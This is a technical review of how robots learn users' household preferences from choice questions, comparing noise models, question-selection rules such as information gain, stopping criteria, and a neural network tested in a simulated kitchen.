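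It still doesn't separate those two people, since one would mean they are torn between two things they want and the other that they don't care. A third user might not notice the difference between the options, as in Bıyık and colleagues' example of a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

In simulations, users gave consistently fewer wrong answers when they could answer "about equal", but this result depends on how well the simulated users imitate people. The studies with human participants used only forced choices. Participants did report that they couldn't tell some pairs apart, especially when the robot chose its questions by an older method that doesn't account for how hard they are to answer.

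### How well the model fits people

The model is hard to test on people because nobody can look up a person's true penalties. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. Other researchers set the objectives themselves and check whether the program recovers them. Bıyık and colleagues did ask about participants' own preferences, but first had them rank the relevant features to encourage consistent answers. Someone at home who is shown two videos of a robot setting the table may not have thought about how to set it. The travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed discovered some of their preferences only while planning.

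Narcomey and colleagues justify the noise by citing Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people choose with the information and mental capacity they have instead of finding the best option. Bounded rationality is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't imply this formula. People with limited capacity should find it harder to choose between plans that differ in ten ways that nearly cancel out than between plans that differ by one door. But the formula gives both choices the same error rate if the cost gap between the plans is the same.

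#### Overlooked features

People may notice some features of a plan and overlook others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) allows for this by giving each feature its own β. A feature with a β of 0 has no effect on the choice, as if the user hadn't seen it.

A user who overlooks a feature can mislead a robot that assumes a single β. Suppose a user wants the doors closed and the fruit first but watches only the food. When the robot asks the user to choose between the two, this user picks early fruit 73% of the time at β = 1, as would someone who didn't care about doors. Each further question of this kind makes the robot more confident that the user doesn't care about doors, which is wrong. Ordinary noise, by contrast, tends to average out over many answers.

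Merker and colleagues tested a remedy with 12 participants, who compared simulated trajectories of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers gave them four objectives: keep the mug level, keep it low over the table, avoid a laptop, and avoid a person. The robot started with little information about one objective, either the laptop or the person, and asked ten questions. In some conditions it also told participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it.

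Naming the feature significantly improved the reward function the robot recovered. Participants also found the questions easier and reported less mental effort. However, they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

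The result fits the idea that attention is limited, but it isn't direct evidence that people had been overlooking the laptop, because even a fully attentive user would give clearer answers about the laptop after setting the other three objectives aside. The method also changes how the robot interprets the answers, because it assumes the user ignored everything it didn't name. The participants were following assigned objectives, so the study can't show what people overlook when judging their own wishes.

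#### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues question the cost in the formula. Most research assumes that people compare the total reward earned during each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When every action has a known result, the regret of a clip in terms of cost is

(cost during the clip + lowest possible cost from its end) − lowest possible cost from its start.

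In one three-action clip from the start of the table-setting task, the robot opens the fridge, picks up the apple and puts it on the table. In another, it opens the fridge, shuts it and opens it again. Each action costs 1 and there are no other costs, so both clips cost 3 and the usual model predicts that the user is equally likely to pick either. The quickest full plan takes eight actions. A plan that starts with the first clip can still take eight, so that clip's regret is 0. A plan that starts with the second takes at least ten, so its regret is 2. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that the user will pick the useful clip 88% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

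Knox and colleagues compared the models using choices collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. People chose between behaviours of a delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. The vehicle gained 50 points for arriving, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a point or more for each move. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that matched people's interests better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites this result in favour of the regret model but notes that the total-reward model still appeals because it is simpler. It also explores the reverse strategy of influencing people so that their answers fit the model.

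The distinction matters much less for a household planner that shows whole plans. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models make identical predictions if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events. Both then have the same lowest possible cost from the start, and nothing is left to do at the end. This is a good reason to show complete trajectories, as Narcomey and colleagues do, even though short clips would take less of the user's time.

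When chance affects the result, judging outcomes and judging decisions can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot hurries with the bowls in one video and drops none, while in the other it walks carefully and drops one. A user who judges outcomes prefers the first video, while a user who judges decisions prefers the second. If the robot wrongly assumes that its user judges decisions, it could learn to hurry. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is presented, so a designer could reduce the risk by telling users which to judge. Their model also requires users to recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

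*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the opposite mistake, in which people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards. The program then learns how each action compares with the best one available and treats that as the reward. For a household robot, this score could be wrong in another kitchen, where different actions are available.

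#### Systematic errors

People also make systematic errors. Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. They used a program to try to infer what each simulated person wanted from that person's actions.

In small random problems, seven of the eight types of irrationality could make a person's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would, if the irrationality had the right strength and the program knew its type and degree. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their priorities, so the program learned almost nothing about which of four sets of priorities they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead pulled out to overtake if they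 cared enough about speed, and watching them gave the program about half the information it needed.

The results reversed when the program wrongly assumed that every person was noisily rational. Its conclusions could then be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further off, and the program concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

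These simulated people were acting, not answering choice questions, but the same kind of error could affect a choice. Suppose a user judges each plan by its worst moment. In one plan the robot bangs three doors, with a penalty of 1 each, and in the other it serves the fruit late, with a penalty of 2. The door-banging plan has the higher total, 3 against 2, but its worst moment is milder, 1 against 2. At β = 1 the user picks the door-banging plan 73% of the time. A robot that adds up penalties would conclude that late fruit is worse than three banged doors, and would then bang doors to serve the fruit on time.

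The designer doesn't need to know exactly how irrational the user is. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a program that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. For short-sighted people, even a somewhat different model of short-sightedness helped. But the designer would first have to find out which errors people make when they compare two videos of a robot.

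## Which question to ask, and when to ask

The kitchen task has 72 sensible plans, so the robot could show the user 2,556 pairs. Few people would answer more than a couple of dozen questions, so the robot needs a rule for choosing the pairs that will teach it most and another for deciding when to stop. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so most methods look only one question ahead. They score the pairs using the robot's current beliefs, show the user the best one, update the beliefs with the answer, and repeat.

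### Volume removal and information gain

Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, credit the older rule, volume removal, to Sadigh and colleagues. Partway through the Bayesian update, when the robot has multiplied its beliefs by the chance of the answer but not yet rescaled them, they add up to less than 1. Volume removal chooses the question for which the robot expects this total to shrink the most. If p is the robot's estimate of the chance that the user picks plan A, the score is

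1 − p² − (1 − p)².

The score is highest, at ½, when p is ½. The rule therefore looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict.

Suppose the robot shows the user two copies of the tidy plan. Any user would pick each copy half the time, so every belief halves and the total falls from 1 to ½, which is the best possible score. Rescaling then returns every belief to its previous value, so the robot has learned nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the top score. An answer can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know what the user wants or because the user has no reason to prefer either option, and volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases.

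*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed information gain as a remedy. This rule measures uncertainty by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a choice among four equally likely users has 2. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the user, which equals

(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the user's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the candidate users).

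If a question offers two identical plans, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. A question scores well if the robot can't guess the answer but the user would find it easy to choose.

The table compares four questions for the four equally likely users from the earlier example, who want only the doors closed, only the fruit first, both, or neither. As before, each penalty is 1 and β is 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
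|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same plan twice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doors closed or fruit first | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.080 |
| Doors closed or open, all else equal | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.041 |
| Both wishes met or neither | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.066 |

Volume removal gives the useless question the same score as the most informative one. It also ranks the question about doors alone above the question about both wishes or neither, although the second question has higher information gain.

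The best question here offers two plans that each meet a different one of the two wishes, because users who want only one wish met tend to choose different plans. When one plan meets both wishes and the other meets neither, three of the four users tend to choose the same plan and the fourth picks at random, so the robot can guess the answer correctly 71% of the time before asking.

Even the best question removes only 0.080 bits of the robot's 2 bits of uncertainty, because a user with a penalty of 1 makes the wrong choice 27% of the time. With β at 10, the gains rise to 0.50 bits for one wish against the other, 0.31 for the doors alone and 0.29 for both against neither. The last two have swapped places, so the ranking of the questions depends partly on how reliable the designer assumes the user to be.

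Looking only one question ahead can also make the robot repeat itself. Suppose it asks the user to choose between closed doors and early fruit, and the user picks closed doors. With β at 1, asking the same question again has a gain of 0.072, and no other question in the table has a gain above 0.066. But the robot would probably learn nothing new, because the user would remember the first answer.

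### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated settings: a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle, and an abstract system described by six numbers. In each setting, the robot chose its questions from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, and they ran the test 100 times with different random preferences. In all four settings, the robot needed fewer questions to get close to the true preferences when it used information gain. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes in their answers, especially early on.

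Allowing the answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because identical plans no longer get the top score. In the kitchen example, with the settings Bıyık and colleagues used for this answer, a question that offers the same plan twice scores 0.64, and one that compares one wish with the other scores 0.66. Learning was still faster with information gain than with volume removal.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for the car and the tossing robot, and 12 for a physical Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. In each test, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. They also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, but only for the car and the tossing robot.

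At the end of those two tests, each participant saw two trajectories, one based on what the robot had learned with each rule. Participants significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is weaker evidence than the ease ratings, because participants rated their agreement with a statement that the information-gain trajectory matched their preferences better, and people tend to agree with statements they are given. The ease ratings avoid this problem because participants rated one question at a time.

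Bıyık and colleagues cite later work suggesting that easy questions can make users think the robot has learned less than it has.

### Answers that would not change the plan

Information gain gives equal weight to every reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it affects what the robot does. In the kitchen example, the ten-action plan serves the fruit first and leaves every door closed. If nothing else matters to the user, this plan suits all four candidates, including the one who doesn't care. The robot would keep asking questions even though no answer could lead to a better plan.

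*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and proposes a more general rule. The designer first chooses a measure of how similar two sets of preferences are in practice, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same order. For each possible answer to a question, the robot works out what it would then believe about the user and draws two candidate users at random from that belief. It picks the question for which the two candidates would be most alike on average. If the measure is whether the same plan would suit both candidates, every question in the kitchen example scores the same, and the robot has no reason to ask any of them.

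The rule can also account for where the robot will work. A robot might learn from videos of one kitchen and then move to another, where the user's feelings about the drawer matter much more. Ellis and colleagues calculate similarity on examples from the new setting. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task, they report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning preferences that carry over to new settings.

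An earlier alternative by Wilde and colleagues looks for two plausible users who would each be badly served by the other's best plan, then shows the real user those two plans. This directly targets serious mistakes. But the robot must find the best plan for every candidate user it considers, which is easy for four candidates in a small kitchen but slow for thousands in a large one.

### Questions about what the robot has not yet learned

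The robot needs fewer questions if it starts with some idea of what the user wants. Bıyık and colleagues had simulated users demonstrate the task once before answering questions. After one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot had learned as much as from 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 with the robot arm. They also prove that if the robot chooses its questions by information gain, it learns, on average, at least as much by seeing the demonstration first as by seeing it afterwards.

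With the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving a good demonstration with an arm, since a poor one can lead to a confident but wrong estimate of what the user wants.

Merker and colleagues try to correct this kind of false confidence. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop without thinking much about how close it comes to people. The robot could then wrongly infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and would have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

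The method first sorts the task's features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well. For features they covered badly, it discards its estimates and treats all values as equally plausible. For features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a value close to zero. A language model judges how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The robot then selects questions by information gain as usual, which leads it to ask about the badly covered features because nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about them.

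In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, the researchers compared the corrected starting beliefs with the standard method, which keeps everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations. They scored each method by the true quality of the trajectories it ranked highest. On average, the correction raised the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of a task near a stove.

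Their study with 12 participants, in which the robot sometimes named the feature it was unsure about, also tested the corrected beliefs. The corrected beliefs significantly improved what the robot learned and made naming the feature more helpful, but they didn't change how hard participants found the work. However, the researchers told the robot which features had been taught badly, which it wouldn't know in a home. In simulation, when a well-taught feature was wrongly listed as badly taught, the robot discarded good information and had more left to learn.

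Naming a feature can also reduce how much the robot learns. Suppose the robot asks the user to choose between closed doors and early fruit, but adds that it is unsure about the doors and would like the user to focus on them. If the user complies and ignores the fruit, the information gain falls from 0.080 to 0.041 bits, all of it about the doors. A user who considered both features would have provided almost as much information about the doors (0.039 bits) and some about the fruit. Directing the user's attention therefore helps mainly when the user would otherwise have overlooked the doors, or when the robot already knows about the fruit.

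Merker and colleagues found in simulations that when only one feature was unclear, naming it in every question helped at first, but performance then declined. The robot learned from the answers that the feature mattered but not how to weigh it against the others, so it shifted weight from the others to that feature. They suggest widening the user's attention again as the robot learns, but leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions partway would confuse people.

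### The cost of a question

Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty. The penalty can reflect how long the user takes to answer, how many similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the two options are to compare. The robot asks the question with the highest score and stops when every question's score is negative.

This can change which question the robot asks. Suppose the penalty is 0.06 bits for a question whose plans differ in two ways, and 0.01 bits for one whose plans differ in one way. The question that sets one wish against the other then scores 0.080 − 0.06 = 0.020, and the question about the doors alone scores 0.041 − 0.01 = 0.031. The robot asks the simpler question, although it is less informative. A penalty for repetition would also make the robot less likely to ask the same thing twice.

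Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof adds up the value of later questions as if the robot had chosen them all in advance. A robot that picks each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes do better by continuing. For example, suppose each question costs 0.65 bits, and asking whether the user cares more about food or doors gains 0.6. A question about the details of doors gains only 0.5 bits at the start, because users who care about food would answer it at random. Once the user has chosen doors, it gains about 0.92 bits, and a question about food gains the same if the user has chosen food. The two questions together would gain 1.52 bits for a cost of 1.3, but a robot following the rule stops before asking the first.

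In their simulations, the rule stopped close to the best point on average. Setting the penalty for asking is harder, because someone has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the user's time.

Users also have to wait while the robot finds a question. In an earlier study that used volume removal with the Fetch robot, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several of the 15 participants complained about the delay. The APReL library can avoid this by preparing several questions at once. The highest-scoring questions would be nearly identical, so it also selects for variety. The user waits less but has to answer more questions, because the robot can't adapt each one to the previous answer.

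### Asking while the robot is planning

A robot can also wait to ask until it has a decision to make. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built a planner that stops to ask for advice when it is unsure how to continue. It breaks each task into smaller ones, and there are often several ways to do this. For example, it could divide "fetch a bowl" into steps that use the cupboard or steps that use the drawer.

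For each option, the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and calculates

1/(length of the plan so far) + 1/(number of goals still unmet) + (pieces of advice for the option − pieces of advice against it).

The planner turns the scores into probabilities, using an exponential formula like the one for noisy choices. If the entropy of these probabilities is above 0.5, it asks the expert. The expert replies with a rule that can be as general or specific as they like, such as "when the baby is asleep, prefer the cupboard to the drawer". The planner saves the rule and applies it whenever the same situation comes up.

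In the kitchen, suppose the cupboard option leads to a plan of 9 steps and the drawer option to one of 11, with one goal unmet in each case. The scores are 1.11 and 1.09, so the entropy is close to its maximum and the planner asks. The expert's rule adds 1 to the cupboard's score and subtracts 1 from the drawer's, which cuts the entropy by about half. With this formula, the planner will ask at nearly every choice that no earlier advice covers, because the two scores rarely differ enough for it to choose without asking. The formula doesn't take into account how bad a wrong choice would be.

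Das and colleagues tested the planner on 12 types of problem, with a limit of 10 minutes. It solved a larger share of the problems than planners that received all their advice in advance, asked at random moments, or had no advice. It also found the shortest plans on average. When advice applied, it changed the planner's decision 87% of the time, compared with 77% for advice given in advance. The planner had received 80% of its advice by 60% of the way through the plan, which fits the researchers' argument that early advice saves more because it affects more later steps.

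The researchers acted as the experts and knew how the planner worked, so the results don't show how well ordinary users could answer. The planner also used their advice to find a good plan quickly, not to define which plan was best. A user who wants fruit before dishes is expressing a preference about the plan itself. The mechanism could still decide when to ask about such a preference, but the experiments don't test that.

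### Asking while the robot is working

*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) makes questions part of the plan. Its main example is a robot that guides tourists around a town. The robot may meet each visitor only once, so a long interview at the start would be inappropriate. It could instead ask during the tour whether the visitor likes the outdoors, and use the answer to choose between a hill and a café.

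The designer lists the facts about the user that affect the value of a plan, such as whether the user likes the outdoors. These facts are unknown at the start, and each question is an action that reveals one of them. Like other actions, a question has a cost and can have preconditions, so the designer can allow the robot to ask about museums only at a museum. The plan has a branch for each answer. Its value is the total, over all possible users, of the goals it achieves minus the cost of the actions and questions.

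A kitchen example shows when a question is worth including. Half of users want the blue bowl from the drawer, and giving them any other bowl carries a penalty of 6. The other half don't mind which bowl they get. Using the drawer takes two extra minutes, and each minute adds a penalty of 1.

| Strategy | User wants the blue bowl | User doesn't mind | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cupboard | 6 | 0 | 3 |
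| Always use the drawer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then decide | 2 | 0 | 1, plus the question |

The robot should ask the question if the penalty for asking is less than 1. It must ask before it fetches a bowl, because the answer has no value afterwards. Unlike information gain, this calculation ignores any uncertainty that doesn't affect the plan.

Searching through every branch was feasible only for small problems, so Lindsay and colleagues adapted a faster planner. It replaces each question with two ordinary actions, one for each answer, and treats the answer as something it can choose. With this change alone, the planner would never ask anything useful, because it could fetch the cupboard bowl and then "choose" the answer that the user doesn't mind. The researchers therefore score each goal when the robot achieves it. If the robot doesn't yet know the relevant fact, the goal gets an average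 or minimum value, so the planner can score higher by asking first.

Compared with a planner that couldn't ask questions and planned for the average user, a robot that could ask only at suitable moments reduced total costs by 7.4% in the tour-guide problems, 8.0% in a task about giving instructions and 6.7% in one about planetary rovers. When it could ask at any time, the reductions were 8.5%, 9.9% and 9.4%, plus 6.6% in a bartending task. Restricting questions to suitable moments therefore made the reductions in the first three tasks only 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points smaller.

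These savings depend on artificial users whose answers are always accurate and whose preferences follow exactly from a few yes-or-no facts. If answers were sometimes wrong, each question would be less useful. The method also worked only for problems of moderate size. The smallest problems left no opportunity to ask questions, and in the largest the planner sometimes gave up on all the goals, whether or not it asked questions.

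### Showing plans or asking in words

Lindsay and colleagues' robot asks users directly what they like and dislike, whereas a choice question shows them two plans. Asking directly is quicker, but users may not know what they would accept until they see the options, like the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for AI agents that plan trips. Each task starts with a request that is stricter than necessary. For example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. An agent talks to a simulated user with hidden preferences and then revises the request. A separate planner then looks for a trip that fits the revised request.

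The agent has a budget of 10 units. Each answer to a question uses one unit, as does each judgment of a plan. The researchers gave the same language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four strategies and tested each on 88 trips. In the table, recall is the share of acceptable plans that the revised request allows, and precision is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. Both give less weight to borderline plans. The last column shows how often the planner's final trip was acceptable to the simulated user.

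| Strategy | Recall | Precision | Acceptable trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the request unchanged | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Ask about preferences in words | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 23% | 7% | 19% |
| Show single plans outside the request | 44% | 14% | 35% |
| Guess a trade-off and test it with a pair of plans | 29% | 15% | 26% |

Showing single plans led to far more acceptable options than asking questions did, with about the same precision. Most of the benefit came from the first few units of feedback. After that, recall kept rising but the final trips didn't improve, because the planner has to find only one good plan and could still choose many bad ones. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also produced better revisions with the two strategies that showed plans.

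The advantage was smaller for the final trip. When the researchers let Gemini 3.6 Flash freely mix questions and plans in three agent programs, 31% to 36% of its trips were acceptable, about the same as when it only showed single plans. Its revisions were worse, as measured by a score that combines recall and precision.

The simulated user may also have put verbal questions at a disadvantage. By design, it never gave numbers or thresholds, so an agent that asked how low a rating the traveller would accept couldn't get a figure. Zhang and colleagues argue that real people often can't say this in advance either. They compared the simulated user's choices with those of 20 participants. The majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the participants were tied in the other. But the participants only chose between plans for a traveller described to them, so the study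 supports the simulated user's reactions to plans but not its answers to verbal questions.

Pairs of plans, the format closest to a choice question, did worse overall than single plans, partly because each pair used two units of the budget. The agent also had to guess which trade-off to test. It ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 trips, but in those its revisions were more precise than revisions based on single plans (20% against 15%). A household robot with a short list of named soft constraints would have to guess less, because any two constraints on the list could form a candidate trade-off.

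## Learning soft constraints from choices in a simulated kitchen

Narcomey and colleagues tested whether a robot could infer several soft constraints at once from a user's answers to ten choice questions. They simulated both the robot and the users, so they could check each prediction against the user's true preference. When users made no mistakes, a neural network predicted 72% of preferences correctly, and a simple search for preferences that fit all the answers predicted 90%. The network did better than the search when users made mistakes, but it still predicted at most 22% correctly at the noise level the researchers call typical (β = 1).

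### A preference with three parts

Each simulated user's preference covers three things:

- the state of the doors and drawers when the robot finishes
- the number of doors and drawers the robot operates
- the order in which the robot does the parts of the task

Each part takes one of a few values. For the final state of the doors, for example, the values could be "closed", "open" and "no preference". A preference is a list with one value for each part,

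V = ⟨v¹, v², v³⟩,

such as ⟨closed, few, fruit first⟩.

Each value sets a cost between −1 and 1 for the steps of a trajectory, and the planner uses these costs as soft constraints. A trajectory's total cost is the sum over the three parts of the preference. If each broken wish adds 1, then for a user with the preference ⟨closed, few, fruit first⟩, the tidy plan has a cost of 1 because it opens three doors instead of two. The quick plan has a cost of 2 because it leaves doors open and serves the dishes first.

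The researchers gave all three parts fixed, equal costs, so the robot has to work out what the user wants but not how much. Its task is therefore to pick one item from each of three short lists.

Splitting the preference into parts makes it easier to learn. If each part had three values, there would be 27 possible preferences. A network with a single output for all 27 would treat ⟨closed, few, fruit first⟩ and ⟨closed, few, dishes first⟩ as unrelated. With a separate output for each part, the network can learn what "closed" looks like from every user who wants the doors closed, whatever their other preferences. Unlike the earlier method by Mantik, Li and Porteous, this one doesn't assume a linear relationship between what the robot observes and what the user prefers.

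However, separate outputs can't represent connections between the parts. Suppose the robot already knows that a user wants few doors opened, and the user then says that neither the tidy plan nor the quick plan is better. The tidy plan opens one more door, so something must make up for it. If all wishes have equal weight, the user must want either closed doors or early fruit, and have no preference about the other. The network can give each wish a probability of 50%, but it can't represent that the user has exactly one of them. If the robot reads each part separately, it may conclude that the user wants both or neither, either of which contradicts the user's answer.

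### Simulated kitchens and simulated answers

The task is Set Table from *Habitat 2.0*, with a simulated Fetch robot. Narcomey and colleagues wrote a new PDDL description of the task, with extra facts and actions for the three parts of the preference. They produced plans with OPTIC, the planner that handles soft constraints with timing, and carried them out in the simulator.

Each example in their dataset consists of ten questions, a user's ten answers and that user's true preference. The researchers fixed the questions in advance instead of having the robot choose each one based on earlier answers.

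The dataset has 2,627,664 examples. About 1.6 million are for training, and the rest are split equally between validation, which guides the training, and the final test. No pair of trajectories and no user preference appears in more than one of these sets, so the network can't succeed in the test by memorizing which preference went with which videos and has to recombine what it learned about each part.

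No household could supply this many answers, so the designer would train the network once, in simulation. The robot would then need only ten answers from each new user.

To imitate human error, the researchers changed some of the answers at random according to the noisy choice model. They made four versions of the data, one without errors and one each for β = 10, β = 1 and β = 0.5. They trained separate networks on these versions and tested each network on all four, since a designer wouldn't know in advance how many mistakes a real user makes.

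### From ten answers to three predictions

The network processes a question in several steps:

1. A recurrent network called a bidirectional LSTM reads each trajectory forwards and backwards, one step at a time, and summarises it as a list of numbers of fixed length.
2. A lookup table turns the user's answer into another list of numbers.
3. The network joins the summaries of the trajectories to the answers.
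4. Further layers turn the result for all ten questions into three outputs, one for each part of the preference. Each output gives a probability for every value, such as 80% for "closed", 15% for "no preference" and 5% for "open".

During training, the network adjusts its internal weights to bring these probabilities closer to a target. Narcomey and colleagues compared two main targets.

#### The true preference as the target

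The obvious training target is the user's true preference. For a user who wants the doors closed, the target is 100% for "closed", and the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to "closed".

The researchers expected this to cause trouble, because users with different preferences can give identical answers. In the kitchen example, 10 of the 27 possible users pick the tidy plan over the quick one. Of these 10, six want the doors closed, three have no preference and one wants them open. If the robot asks nothing else, the network receives the same input 10 times, with three different targets.

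#### All compatible preferences as the target

The alternative is to give the network a target that reflects this uncertainty. For each example, the researchers look up every example with the same questions and the same answers, and count the values:

P(vⁿ = k | answers) = (matching examples in which part n has value k) / (all matching examples).

In the kitchen, the target for the doors is now 60% "closed", 30% "no preference" and 10% "open" for all ten users. If the robot then asks the user to choose between the tidy plan and a copy that leaves the doors open, and the user picks the closed doors, only six of the ten users still match. The target for the doors becomes 100% "closed", and the target for the order of the items becomes 50% "fruit first", 33% "no preference" and 17% "dishes first".

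The loss for each part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the target and q is the network's output, it is

Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is 0 only when the two match exactly.

This target may bring only a small benefit, because training on single preferences leads towards the same probabilities. If the network is trained on the true preferences of all ten users, its average loss is lowest when it outputs 60%, 30% and 10%. However, it has to learn these probabilities by averaging over many conflicting examples.

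The two targets are also identical whenever only one preference fits the answers, and the results suggest that this was usually true after ten questions without errors.

### Two ways to score a prediction

The study's stricter measure is the true positive rate, the share of users for whom the network predicts all three parts correctly. A prediction with only two correct parts counts as a failure.

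The other measure, the accepted output rate, is the share of predictions that fit all ten of the user's answers as they were before the researchers added any errors. Suppose a user wants the doors closed and doesn't care about the fruit, but every question pairs closed doors with early fruit. A robot that predicts "closed, fruit first" is wrong about the fruit, but the user's answers can't reveal the error. The accepted output rate therefore counts this prediction as correct, although the true positive rate doesn't.

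Narcomey and colleagues compared the networks with a baseline that does no learning. It assumes that the user never makes mistakes, so it lists every preference that fits all ten answers and picks one at random.

The next table gives the true positive rates for the baseline and for networks trained on the distribution of compatible preferences.

| Errors in the test answers | Baseline | Network trained without errors | Network trained at β = 10 | Network trained at β = 1 |
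|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 68% | 17% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 63% | 65% | 17% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 17% | 22% | 13% |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 17% | 12% |

The accepted output rates, for the baseline and the two stronger networks, are slightly higher.

| Errors in the test answers | Baseline | Network trained without errors | Network trained at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% | 77% |
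| β = 10 | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| β = 1 | 8% | 18% | 24% |
| β = 0.5 | 7% | 14% | 19% |

### When users make no mistakes

For at least about 80% of users, ten error-free answers fit only one preference. The baseline is always right when only one preference fits and right half the time when two fit, so it could not average 90% if that share were much lower.

The network was right for only 72% of users, so for at least about 8% of users it missed the only preference that fitted their answers. For 18% of users, its prediction contradicted at least one of their answers. A designer could catch these errors with a simple check that rejects any prediction contradicting the user's answers, but this would be useful only if those answers were reliable.

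### When users make mistakes

The baseline fails after a single wrong answer, because that answer rules out the user's true preference. It only returns preferences that fit the answers it received, so if even one answer has changed, its prediction can't fit the original ten. Its accepted output rate therefore gives the share of users whose ten answers were all unchanged, which was 59% at β = 10 and 8% at β = 1. If every answer was equally likely to change, about 5% of answers changed at β = 10 and 22% at β = 1.

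The network is more tolerant of wrong answers. At β = 10, the network trained with the same amount of noise returned a preference that fitted the original answers for 72% of users, although only 59% had given all ten answers without error. It therefore recovered a suitable preference for at least 13% of users despite at least one wrong answer. This is the study's best evidence that the network can handle inconsistent answers.

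At β = 1, the best network got all three parts right for about 22% of users, three times as many as the baseline. This strict measure may understate how well the network did, since 22% would mean getting each part right about 60% of the time if the parts were equally hard and the errors independent. But a robot that plans with all three parts would still use at least one wrong value for nearly four in five users.

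The comparison with the baseline doesn't show that a neural network is needed, because the baseline is about the least suitable method for users who make mistakes. A fairer comparison would be with a Bayesian update, which lowers the probability of a preference after a conflicting answer without ruling it out. If it had the right costs, β and starting beliefs, and picked the most probable preference, no method could have a higher true positive rate on average. It would match the baseline's 90% when users make no errors and do at least as well as the network when they do. It would also be practical here, since the baseline already goes through the list of possible preferences. Narcomey and colleagues didn't include this comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop to 22% comes from the noise and how much from the network.

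### The effect of noise during training

Some of the drop comes from training. A network that learns from users with β = 1 should be the best for such users, but it got only 13% of them right, compared with 22% for the network trained at β = 10. Even when the test answers had no errors, it was right only 17% of the time. The answers it learned from contained enough information for a better result, but the training didn't extract it.

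The networks trained at β = 0.5 did even worse. With the distribution target, the network scored 9% in all four tests, regardless of how noisy the answers were. The simplest explanation is that it made much the same predictions whatever the user answered, in which case a fixed guess would also score about 9%.

The network trained with light noise (β = 10) scored 4 percentage points lower than the network trained without errors on error-free users, but 5 points higher on users with β = 1. This network would be the safer choice for a real household, where nobody knows β.

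The choice of target made less difference than Narcomey and colleagues had expected. Without errors in the training or test answers, the distribution of compatible preferences gave 72% and the single true preference gave 68%. With training and testing at β = 10, both gave 65%. The small difference makes sense if most sets of answers fit only one preference, since the two targets are then the same.

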